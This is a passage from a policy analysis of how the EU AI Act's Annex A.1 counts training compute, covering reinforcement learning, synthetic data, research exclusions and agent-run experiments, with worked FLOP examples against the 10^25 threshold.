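In one common method, the size and direction of each change depend on how a rollout's score compares with the average for the same task. If 16 of the 64 rollouts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

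Some developers use two more networks, a value function and a reference model. The value function predicts the final score from an unfinished rollout, and the developer can use this prediction in place of the average. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The developer compares the two models' token probabilities and penalises the new model for moving too far from the old one.

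### What do the official texts say?

Recital 97 of the Act lists reinforcement learning among the methods developers typically use to train general-purpose models. In April 2025 the AI Office explicitly counted reinforcement learning from human feedback toward cumulative training compute, but the final annex does not mention it.

The annex directly addresses reinforcement learning only in an exclusion for training "auxiliary" models such as reward models and value functions. The Commission probably thinks at least some reinforcement learning counts toward the total, since otherwise it would hardly have needed that exclusion.

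As of April 2026, neither the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines nor its longer set of answers on the AI Act Service Desk explained how to count reinforcement learning. In the Service Desk answers, however, the Commission defines synthetic data as "artificially created training data produced by algorithms (including other models)", a definition that rollouts fit.

| Component | Status | Reason |
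|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Counted | Directly contributes to parameter updates |
| Generating rollouts | Appears to count | General rule and rule on private synthetic data |
| Training a separate reward model or value function | Excluded | Listed in Annex A.1 |
| Running a reward model, value function or grader | Unclear, probably counts | Affects the updates, and the exclusion covers only training |
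| Running a reference model | Unclear, probably counts | Affects the updates |
| Executing code or a simulated environment | Unclear, usually negligible | Affects the updates but often takes few floating-point operations |

### Weight updates and rollouts

The European Commission counts any compute that directly contributes to weight updates, so if a developer trains twice on the same rollouts, both rounds count.

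The general rule covers the compute used to generate rollouts because the model would have nothing to learn from without them, even though generating them changes no weights. The rule on private synthetic data also covers this compute, including the compute for rollouts that the developer discards before the update.

A provider would gain little by arguing that this rule is meant for finished datasets, whereas rollouts exist for a few minutes as part of the training process. That argument would place rollouts closer to the parameter updates, which count anyway. A provider also could not easily rely on the exclusion for publicly accessible data, since the model normally trains on its rollouts before anyone else could obtain them.

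Erben and colleagues also favour counting rollouts. Under their test, an activity counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because each update changes the model that generates the next batch.

One example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a count limited to weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, and language models usually generate rollouts without such a compute-intensive search, but the example shows how far a count of weight updates alone can fall below the total.

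### Training reward models and value functions

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions, but gives no reason. One possible reason is that a developer can reuse a reward model to train several other models. That explanation fits value functions less well, because each learns to predict the results of one particular model.

The exclusion leaves out much more compute for value functions than for reward models. A 100-billion-parameter reward model trained once on a million pairs of 1,000-token answers takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.01% of the threshold. A value function of the same size usually trains on the rollouts from every step, so its training can take as much compute as updating the language model.

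The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". This wording is hard to apply when the value function is just an extra output added to the language model, because the two then share most of their weights and a single backward pass can train both. Excluding that pass would contradict the rule that compute counts if it directly contributes to the model's parameter updates. The safer reading, though an inference, is to count the shared passes and exclude only the small amount of compute specific to the extra output.

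### Running graders and reference models

The exclusion covers only the compute used to *train* auxiliary models. A provider could argue that the compute used to run them should also be excluded, since the Commission evidently regarded them as separate from the model it was measuring.

Under the general rule, compute used for grading in reinforcement learning appears to count, as does compute used for grading synthetic data, because the scores help determine what the model learns. The exclusion for diagnostic work does not fit, because the grading feeds directly into training. Running a value function or a reference model also affects the size of each weight change.

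Erben and colleagues discuss a case that gives each side some support. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model with direct preference optimisation, a related technique that uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of a new batch of rollouts at each step. Several models wrote the answers, and another model graded them. The developer also ran a reference model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each answer.

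The study treats the answers and grades as largely reusable for training other models, which under its test is a reason to exclude the compute used to produce them. The reference model's probabilities are specific to the model being trained, which is a reason to include the compute used to calculate them. Under the Commission's rules, however, the compute used to generate the answers counts if the answers are private.

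In reinforcement learning, the grader scores rollouts that the current version of the model has just produced, so the grades are harder to reuse. By the study's logic, the compute used to run the grader should therefore probably count. However, attributing the compute of auxiliary models is partly intractable, according to the study.

### Code and simulated environments

When a model learns to program or operate software, the developer also has to run the code, tests, web browsers or simulations that respond to its actions. The Guidelines do not mention this computation, but the general rule could cover it because the results affect what the model learns.

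The answer usually makes little difference to the total, because ordinary software performs relatively few floating-point operations. If each of 64,000 rollouts keeps a processor core busy for ten minutes at 10 billion floating-point operations per second, they use about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP altogether, less than 0.1% of the compute for the step calculated below. Running these environments can take a lot of time and money, but the threshold is based only on the number of floating-point operations.

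Reinforcement learning environments that contain neural networks can take a lot of compute to run. If a developer uses a language model to play a customer, for example, the model's forward passes can take as much compute as generating the rollouts. A detailed physics simulation can also need many floating-point operations. Providers have more reason to record the compute for these environments than for simpler ones, even though it is unclear whether that compute counts toward the cumulative total.

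### One step in numbers

Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters that generates 64,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 640 million tokens in total. By the usual approximations, generation takes 2 operations per parameter for each token and a weight update takes 6:

- **Generation:** 2 × 100 billion × 640 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP
- **Update on all rollouts:** 6 × 100 billion × 640 million ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP

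The step takes about 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. But developers often drop some rollouts before the update. If all 64 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Dropping these rollouts saves update compute but not the compute already used to generate them.

| Rollouts kept | Generation (FLOP) | Update (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Generation's share |
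|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 5.1 × 10^20 | 25% |
| Half | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 40% |
| One third | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 50% |
| One tenth | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 77% |

If the developer drops half the rollouts, a count of weight updates alone captures only 60% of the compute for the step.

The components whose status is unclear can also be large. A reference model of the same size adds about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if it processes every rollout. A grader of that size that reads each rollout and writes a 1,000-token assessment adds about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Together they would raise the total for the step by more than half, from 5.1 × 10^20 to 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A reward model with a billion parameters would add only about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

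### Reinforcement learning by another company

It is less certain whether rollouts count under the European Commission's narrow definition of training compute, which applies to models without systemic risk. The definition may exclude them, as it does ordinary synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues treat inputs that depend on the model's current state as contributing directly to parameter updates.

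This can matter to a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose the original model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company becomes a provider if it uses more than 3.0 × 10^24. It runs 7,000 steps like the one above and keeps all the rollouts. The updates take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the limit, but generation brings the total to 3.6 × 10^24, above it. The Guidelines do not say which figure to use. The larger figure seems better supported, since generating new rollouts is an integral part of each step.

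### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

The published figures are few and rest on different measures. Most cover post-training as a whole, which combines reinforcement learning with other fine-tuning.

Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B, an older type of model, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training compute. In this stage, the model learned from example answers, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took the number of training steps from Meta's report but guessed the number of examples per step from the pre-training setup. If Meta used a tenth as many examples per step, the share would be 0.1%.

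DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used much more reinforcement learning. The study's figure of about 20% for post-training comes from a 2025 analysis by Ege Erdil, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. If the other 80% was V3's pre-training of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek itself later gave a lower figure. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it reported about 147,000 chip hours for the work on top of V3, or 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours. At the same utilisation, that is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the amount the 20% estimate implies. Lower utilisation during generation would reduce the FLOP figure further.

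The share has since grown at DeepSeek. The company put the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. That figure measures cost, not FLOP, and it includes more than reinforcement learning.

These figures leave a wide range of possible shares for other companies. They also date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a weak guide to what developers are training in late 2026. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a year earlier they would probably not have anticipated such a large shift toward post-training.

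### Why pre-training estimates fall short

The shortcut 6 × P × D estimates total compute well only if D covers all the training and little compute is used outside the weight updates. Many public estimates count only pre-training tokens in D, so they leave out reinforcement learning, however much of it the developer does.

A simple extension covers both phases of a dense model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D + (2 + 6k) × P × T

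D is the number of pre-training tokens, T is the number of tokens in the rollouts and k is the share of those tokens used in the update. The formula assumes that the developer trains on each kept rollout once. It leaves out other fine-tuning, synthetic data and the unclear components, such as graders.

For the 100-billion-parameter model, pre-training on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 5,000 reinforcement learning steps, with all rollouts kept, takes about 2.6 × 10^24 more. This brings the total to about 1.16 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while pre-training alone is below it.

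A provider that has planned 5,000 reinforcement learning steps can't reasonably leave them out of its best estimate, even though the true total in this example is 28% above the pre-training figure, which is within the Commission's 30% margin.

Long rollouts add to the error because the shortcut leaves out attention. If the model's layers have a width of 10,000, attention adds about 8% to the compute for a 10,000-token rollout, but about 83% for one of 100,000 tokens. A model can produce or read 100,000 tokens when it spends hours on a programming task.

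In April 2025, the AI Office planned to let providers compare only their expected pre-training compute with the threshold before the main run, because they might not yet know how much compute later training would use. The European Commission now expects providers to estimate the cumulative total at that stage, so they have to forecast the compute for reinforcement learning months in advance.

### Why are outside estimates hard?

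An outsider can estimate pre-training compute from just the number of active parameters and training tokens, which some developers publish. Estimating reinforcement learning compute also requires the number of steps, the number of rollouts per step, the average rollout length and the share of rollouts discarded. The average length can change considerably during training as the model learns to reason for longer.

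The uncertainties in an outsider's estimate multiply. Suppose an outsider knows that a dense model has 100 billion parameters and assumes that the developer kept every rollout. The outsider estimates 2,000 to 8,000 steps, 32,000 to 128,000 rollouts per step and 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per rollout. Each range spans a factor of four, so the compute estimate spans a factor of 64, from about 2.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The lowest figure would add little to most large pre-training runs, while the highest exceeds the threshold on its own.

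Chip records would narrow the range of estimates, but developers rarely publish them for reinforcement learning. A developer may also generate rollouts on different chips from those it uses for the updates, or send the rollouts to another company's grader. An estimate based on the size of the training cluster could therefore miss part of the compute.

Test scores are also a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning used. Erben and colleagues say that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single one, and that R1's post-training produced improvements out of proportion to the compute it used. A large gain in mathematics could therefore come from a modest amount of well-chosen reinforcement learning or from a much larger run.

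## Why do experiments and research fall outside the measure?

Most of the compute developers spend on experiments and research doesn't count toward the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission lists two such exclusions in Annex A.1. One covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", as when exploratory research leads to more efficient training techniques. The other covers "purely diagnostic processes" that don't enhance capabilities, such as evaluations and red-teaming.

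The first exclusion covers experiments that contribute only knowledge to the main model. Suppose a team trains two models with a billion parameters each, one with an old design and one with a new design. The new design learns faster, so the team deletes both models and uses that design for its main model. The compute for both trials stays out of the total because only knowledge passed from them to the main model. If the team had instead kept the better trial model and used it to generate private text for training the main model, the forward passes that produced the text would count.

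The Commission says that providers "need not" include this compute, so they may include it if separating it is too much trouble. A developer far below the threshold might report everything that ran on its training cluster, including evaluations, but one at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, has good reason to subtract the evaluations.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

Evaluations take little compute because they normally need only forward passes. If a model with 100 billion parameters attempts 10,000 tasks and processes 100,000 tokens on each, the evaluation takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.002% of the threshold. Excluding evaluations will almost never change a model's classification, but it ensures that a provider can't lower its total by testing less.

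The word "purely" limits the exclusion. If a developer adds red-teaming transcripts to its training data, they become private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts, along with the compute used to train on them.

Developers also use evaluations to choose between versions of a model. A developer might save 20 snapshots late in training, test them all and release the one with the best scores. These tests are arguably not purely diagnostic, because they affect what the released model can do, although they do not change the weights of the chosen snapshot. The Guidelines do not cover this case, and the tests usually use too little compute to matter.

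### Failed, abandoned and restarted runs

The Commission's examples do not settle several common cases. The table gives the most likely answer for each, but only the answer on reused weights follows directly from a rule in the annex.

| Compute used for | Counts toward the released model? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small models that help predict how a large one will perform | No | People learn from the results |
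| A hyperparameter search | Probably not | People learn from the results |
| A large run that the developer abandons before starting afresh | Probably not | Only lessons survive |
| Steps that a crash undoes | Probably not | The weight changes do not survive |
| An abandoned run whose weights the developer reuses | Yes, up to the point of reuse | Rule on existing weights |
| A separate model that the developer never releases | No, unless its weights or private outputs go into the released model | General rule |

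Scaling experiments are the clearest case of research that falls outside the measure. Suppose a developer trains models with 1, 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Together, the four runs take about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The engineers plot each model's error against its compute and extend the line to predict the error of a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. They use the prediction to decide how large the main model should be and how much data it needs, then discard the small models.

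One such series uses negligible compute, but developers repeat them to compare designs and data. Two hundred series would use about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting them would raise the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model in the systemic-risk class.

The wording excludes **an abandoned run** less clearly. Suppose a developer stops its main run after 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP because the model has stopped improving. It corrects the settings, starts again from random weights and completes a second run using 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The first run was not exploratory research, since the developer meant to release the result, and under Recital 111 it was an activity "intended to enhance" capabilities. But the exclusion depends on how compute contributed, and the released model contains nothing from the first run. The total should therefore be 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, not 1.3 × 10^25.

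Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They recommend counting only the final training run and ignoring discarded branches of development, because such branches advance the field more than they improve any one model. They mainly mean runs that test an idea, but their annex also excludes failed experiments without mentioning size.

If the developer instead resumes from a snapshot saved before the problem began, the compute used to reach that snapshot counts because the final model builds on its weights. If the snapshot was saved at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, that amount counts and the remaining 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP does not. A provider that relies on this distinction should record which snapshot each run started from.

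A developer that had expected to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would already have notified the Commission, even if it later scrapped the run before producing a model. The Guidelines have no procedure for withdrawing the notice, though the developer would presumably tell the AI Office.

**Crashes** cause smaller losses. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and after a hardware failure they reload the latest copy and repeat the lost steps. If they save a copy every hour, they lose an average of half an hour of work per crash. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours lowered chip utilisation by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

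The lost steps did update the model's weights, and the Commission counts any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. But the developer discarded those updates, so they contributed nothing to the finished model. Excluding the lost steps also matches the Commission's exclusion of recomputed activations, which likewise repeat work already done.

Deliberate rewinds can be larger. If a model's error suddenly jumps, engineers may go back several days and skip the data that seems to have caused it. Suppose they repeat 5% of a run that would otherwise have taken 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the tokens behind the final weights gives 9.8 × 10^24, while counting chip hours gives about 1.03 × 10^25. A provider that uses chip hours would need to subtract the repeated work to stay below the threshold.

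### Choosing the best of several runs

Sometimes a developer trains several models to choose the best one, not to learn anything from the others. Suppose it trains five full-size models that differ only in their random starting weights, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the one with the best scores. The total is either 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, if only the released model's training counts, or 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, if all five runs count.

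The lower figure has stronger support. The four discarded models contributed no weights or data to the chosen one, and both the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues exclude discarded versions. Five runs of the same recipe also tend to produce similar models, so multiplying the total by five would greatly overstate the chosen model's capabilities. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data supports the higher figure by analogy. Under that rule, all 100 samples count because the developer needed them to find the best 10, just as it needed five models to find the best one. But the rule concerns data, not models.

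Automated searches raise the same problem. In population-based training, a program trains many copies of a model with different settings, periodically replaces the weights of the weaker copies with those of the stronger ones, and varies the settings again. A search with 20 copies at 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP each uses 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but the final weights come from a single chain of copies that used only 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

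The chain counts under the rule on existing weights. Whether the rest counts is uncertain, because the program applied the results itself and no human had to learn anything. The final annex doesn't settle this, because the Commission left out the AI Office's April 2025 proposal to expressly exclude hyperparameter tuning.

### Models that a developer never releases

The Act has its own exemptions for research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

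These exemptions concern whether the Act applies to an activity at all, while Annex A.1 concerns which operations to add up for a model that the Act covers. The exemptions therefore don't explain why research compute doesn't count. If they removed all development before release from the total, they would also remove pre-training, which is the largest item. They also can't free a provider from notifying a model that it plans to release, because Article 52 can require notice before training ends.

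If a company trains a model with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it only to test ideas, the company probably has no duties for that model. The compute does not count toward its next model unless the next model reuses the first model's weights or learns from its private outputs.

A model can be on the market even if nobody outside the company has access to it. In its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission counts models that a company uses for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", and models whose internal use affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer's private model for deciding claims would probably qualify. A model that only helps engineers design the next model is a harder case, because the company might be able to provide its products or services without it.

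### Why leave research out?

The Commission gives only one reason, within the exclusions themselves, which is that evaluations do not enhance capabilities and research enhances them only through what people learn. The Commission does not explain why it matters that people do the learning. The reasons below are inferences from the Act and from the outside experts' study.

Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for "its training", meaning the training of one model, and an experiment trains a different model or none. This is a strong argument from the text, but it can't explain the whole rule, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, which doesn't train the new model either.

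Compute is also useful to regulators because it reflects a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, which help predict its capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs predicted text better. The comparison used the compute for each model's own training. Running more failed experiments doesn't make the final model larger or add to its training data, and the study provides no evidence that research compute predicts a model's capability.

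A third reason is that a company can use the results of one experiment in many models. Suppose it uses 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to find a better way to filter training data, then applies the method to four models. It could count the whole amount toward the first model, a quarter toward each model, or the whole amount toward every model. If it divides the compute equally, the earlier models' totals fall each time it trains another model with the method. If it publishes the method, competitors benefit too, and it is unclear whether they should add a share to their own totals.

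Erben and colleagues compare the results of discarded experiments to insights from earlier published work, which new models also benefit from without anyone counting the compute behind them. Discussing auxiliary models, they make the related point that even if researchers could measure how much an outside source had improved a model, they could not reliably convert the improvement into a share of compute.

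The difficulty of allocating shared compute among models can't fully explain the exclusion, though, because several models can also share a synthetic dataset, and the Commission apparently expects each provider to count all of the compute behind it. The difference is that a provider can identify the data that went into a model more confidently than it can list the lessons from experiments that shaped it.

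Research totals are also hard to forecast. A provider has to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, when it knows how many chips it has reserved for that run. Its researchers will keep experimenting during training, often for several models at once, and they can't know in advance which results will be useful. Including research would therefore make the provider's estimate less reliable.

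### How much compute does this leave out?

The exclusion appears to cover most of a leading developer's spending on R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

Epoch AI based the total on reports of OpenAI's compute expenses. OpenAI owned almost no AI hardware in 2024, so its cloud spending covered nearly all of its compute. Epoch then estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final training run of each model OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. It left out derisking runs, the experimental runs that developers use to prepare for a final training run.

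Each part of this estimate is uncertain. OpenAI does not publish the training compute of its models, so Epoch estimated it. The release window is only a proxy for what OpenAI trained during 2024, so the remaining 90% includes compute for any model trained that year but released after the window. But the broad conclusion can hold despite a large error. If the final runs had used three times as much compute as Epoch estimated, they would still have accounted for only 30% of R&D compute.

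The 90% differs from the share that the EU rules exclude because Epoch includes all synthetic data generation in it, whereas the Commission counts that work toward training compute if the data is private. If $1 billion of the $5 billion had gone to private synthetic data for the released models, 30% of the spending would have counted. The estimate also measures dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than a large training run, so their share of the operations was probably smaller than their share of the cost.

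*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a 2026 follow-up by Epoch AI, notes that the earlier estimate covered only one company in one year, but supports the same general conclusion.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report estimates that training cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not disclose how much those cost.

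At the same $2 per hour and the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million on H100 chips. A company that spent $1 billion on experiments could therefore use almost 90 times the threshold amount of compute without adding anything to the total for the model it released.

Current shares are less certain because budgets have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure covers all of its compute, including what it uses to serve customers, and is not broken down into experiments and final training runs.

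### What the notified figure doesn't reveal

The Commission can learn from a provider's notice roughly how much compute went into one model, but not how much compute the company uses for research or whether that amount is growing.

A regulator that tracks only final training runs could see compute fall while the total used for development rises. For example, Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But it thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

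The figure also doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work. The provider reports a single sum that includes both training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code. The sum excludes research, whether on detecting deception in models or on faster learning. Two companies could both report 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP even if one devoted a third of its research compute to safety and the other almost none.

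Asking providers to report safety compute separately would not be simple. Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that improve safety are often hard to separate from those that improve capabilities, and that safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. For example, a method for finding out why a model gives false answers could serve both purposes. They use this to argue against exempting safety training from the count, but any reporting category for safety compute would have the same problem.

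The voluntary Code of Practice deals with safety resources separately. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.2 requires providers to give those responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. The measure doesn't set a minimum share of the company's compute, and providers don't include the compute they allocate this way in the figure they notify.

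The European Commission explains that a provider must also keep technical documentation on computational resources and energy use, and that the AI Office can request this documentation. It is about the model too, so the AI Office would probably have to ask specifically about a company's wider research.

### Does the exclusion weaken the threshold?

The strongest argument against leaving research out is that research can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a company uses 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and finds a method that halves the compute needed. A model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP now takes 8.0 × 10^24. It is just as capable, but the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies, and the compute used for the research does not count toward any model's total.

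Counting the research would make compute a worse measure of capability than it is now. The company's first model would have a total of 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a competitor that read about the method could train an equally capable model and report 8.0 × 10^24, a sevenfold difference. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from the leaders can get similar results for a fraction of the cost.

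The Act also lets the Commission lower the threshold as methods improve and designate individual models below it. Both depend on the Commission noticing the improvement. The companies that discover more efficient methods know about them first, and nothing in the notice requires them to report the gain in efficiency.

A second objection is that a developer might call part of its training an experiment to exclude its compute. The general rule limits this, because a run's compute counts if the final model keeps the run's weights or private data, whatever the developer calls it. The rule offers less protection when a developer trains several candidates and keeps one, since it can truthfully say that the final model keeps nothing from the others.

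### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, and suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger for the rules. They argue that one model's training compute is a poor guide to which developers need oversight, and that a trigger based on it can burden small companies that pose little risk.

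A trigger based on a company's spending would count much of what Annex A.1 leaves out. Experiments, abandoned runs and internal models would help determine whether the company fell under the rules, and nobody would have to divide their cost between models. A company like OpenAI would remain covered even in a year when its largest training run was smaller than the year before.

But a company's spending is a poor indicator of what it has built. A carmaker could spend billions on driving software and never train a general-purpose model. A small company could build a highly capable model cheaply by using methods that others had paid to discover, and a spending trigger would miss it. The trigger would miss more such models as research spreads.

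Spending is also harder to compare than FLOP. Using 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million at $2 per chip hour and $22 million at $4, and a company that owns its chips may account for them differently from one that rents. Regulators would need rules on salaries, subsidiaries and joint ventures. A company could also try to stay below the limit by splitting its research among several legal entities.

The EU could not shift these duties from models to companies through the Guidelines. The Act attaches them to models, and although the Commission can adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks, attaching them to companies would almost certainly take new legislation. Even then, businesses that build on a model would still need documentation for that model, whoever made it.

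Most of these objections are weaker if a spending threshold is added to the compute threshold instead of replacing it. Legislators could use spending to decide which companies need internal safety procedures and whistleblower channels, and keep compute to decide which models need evaluation. That would cover large companies that are between big models and small companies that have a capable one, but it would require two sets of rules.

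### When AI agents run the experiments

The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" implies that people read the results of experiments and decide what to do with them. Developers increasingly use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to write training code, run trials and analyse the results. The Commission has not explained how the exclusion applies when agents do this work, so what follows is inference.

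If an agent runs the trials and an engineer reads its report and chooses the settings, a human has learnt from the results. So the exclusion should apply just as it would if a junior colleague had run the trials.

The exclusion is hard to apply when the agent acts on the results itself. Suppose an agent carries out 2,000 trial runs at 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of 4.0 × 10^24. It picks the best mixture of data, changes the settings and starts a main run of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, all without a person studying the trials. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover these trials, and under the general rule they count because they contributed to the model's capabilities. The total would then be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The same trials would have added nothing if an engineer had reviewed them.

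The literal reading has some support. The Commission could have ended the phrase at "lessons learnt", and it describes the general rule as covering all compute that contributed. When a program directly uses experimental results to improve a model, the process also begins to resemble training, in which a computer adjusts a model in response to results.

The case for also excluding research done by AI agents seems stronger. The Commission presents its exclusions as examples, so a provider can argue for a similar one. The practical reasons for excluding research apply equally to agents, because their findings can also inform many models and are just as hard to forecast. Software has run hyperparameter searches for years, and the AI Office's proposed exclusion for them did not depend on who read the results. The Commission probably chose the word "humans" to distinguish knowledge from weights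 and data, without considering automated researchers.

The literal reading would also be easy to get around. A provider could have an engineer approve a one-page summary of the 2,000 trials and claim that a human had learnt from them. The Commission would then have to decide how much a person must understand for the exclusion to apply, and it could hardly check this from outside. Still, a regulator concerned with systemic risk might welcome even a weak incentive to keep people informed about automated research.

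AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that, in its scenario, a leading AI company will use 35% of its compute for experiments under automated research and another 5–10% to run the AI systems that do the research. These figures come from forecasters who expect very rapid automation. If they are even roughly right, how one word is interpreted could decide whether a company's largest use of compute counts toward the threshold.

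The European Commission notes in Annex A.1 that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could settle whether agent-run experiments are excluded without amending the Act. In the meantime, a provider close to the threshold should record the compute for these experiments separately, along with who reviewed the results and who decided to use them.

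## When does the way of counting change a model's classification?

The way of counting can change a model's classification only if its total is near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A hypothetical example shows how near it has to be.

### A full worked case

A developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, the developer had a 400-billion-parameter model privately generate 5 trillion tokens and kept the best fifth. The new model then generates 2 trillion tokens of rollouts in reinforcement learning, and the developer trains it on all of them once.

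| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Training on rollouts | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.16 × 10^25** |

The model is above the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission and report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Other ways of counting give different answers.

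| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the Commission's rules appear to include | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, but only the synthetic samples it kept | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, but with the synthetic data made public | 7.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training only | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
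| Everything, plus 2.0 × 10^25 of experiments | 3.16 × 10^25 | Yes |

Leaving out reinforcement learning brings the total to exactly 10^25 FLOP, and Article 51(2) applies only to totals greater than that. Counting only the kept samples cuts the compute for synthetic data to 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission's rule on discarded samples doesn't allow this. The wording of the annex gives some support for excluding the compute used to generate the data if the developer publishes the data before training, though a court might not accept this. The experiments used nearly two thirds of the developer's compute, but they don't count toward the total if the developer used only what it learned from them.

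The developer could also get below the threshold by changing how it generates the data. If a 100-billion-parameter model had generated the same 5 trillion tokens, generation would have taken 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would then have been 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold whether or not generation counts.

For a model made this way, the lowest total with some support in the rules (7.6 × 10^24 FLOP) is about two thirds of the full total. The way of counting therefore changes the classification only if the full total is between 1.0 × 10^25 and about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If every item were ten times larger, the model would be far above the threshold with or without the synthetic data. The range is wider for distilled models, whose totals can vary severalfold depending on the way of counting.

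### Where do real models stand?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It gives figures for 25 of them, and six of those are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. The table shows some of the 25, along with one model below the threshold.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Treated as known |
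| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and chip rental prices |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
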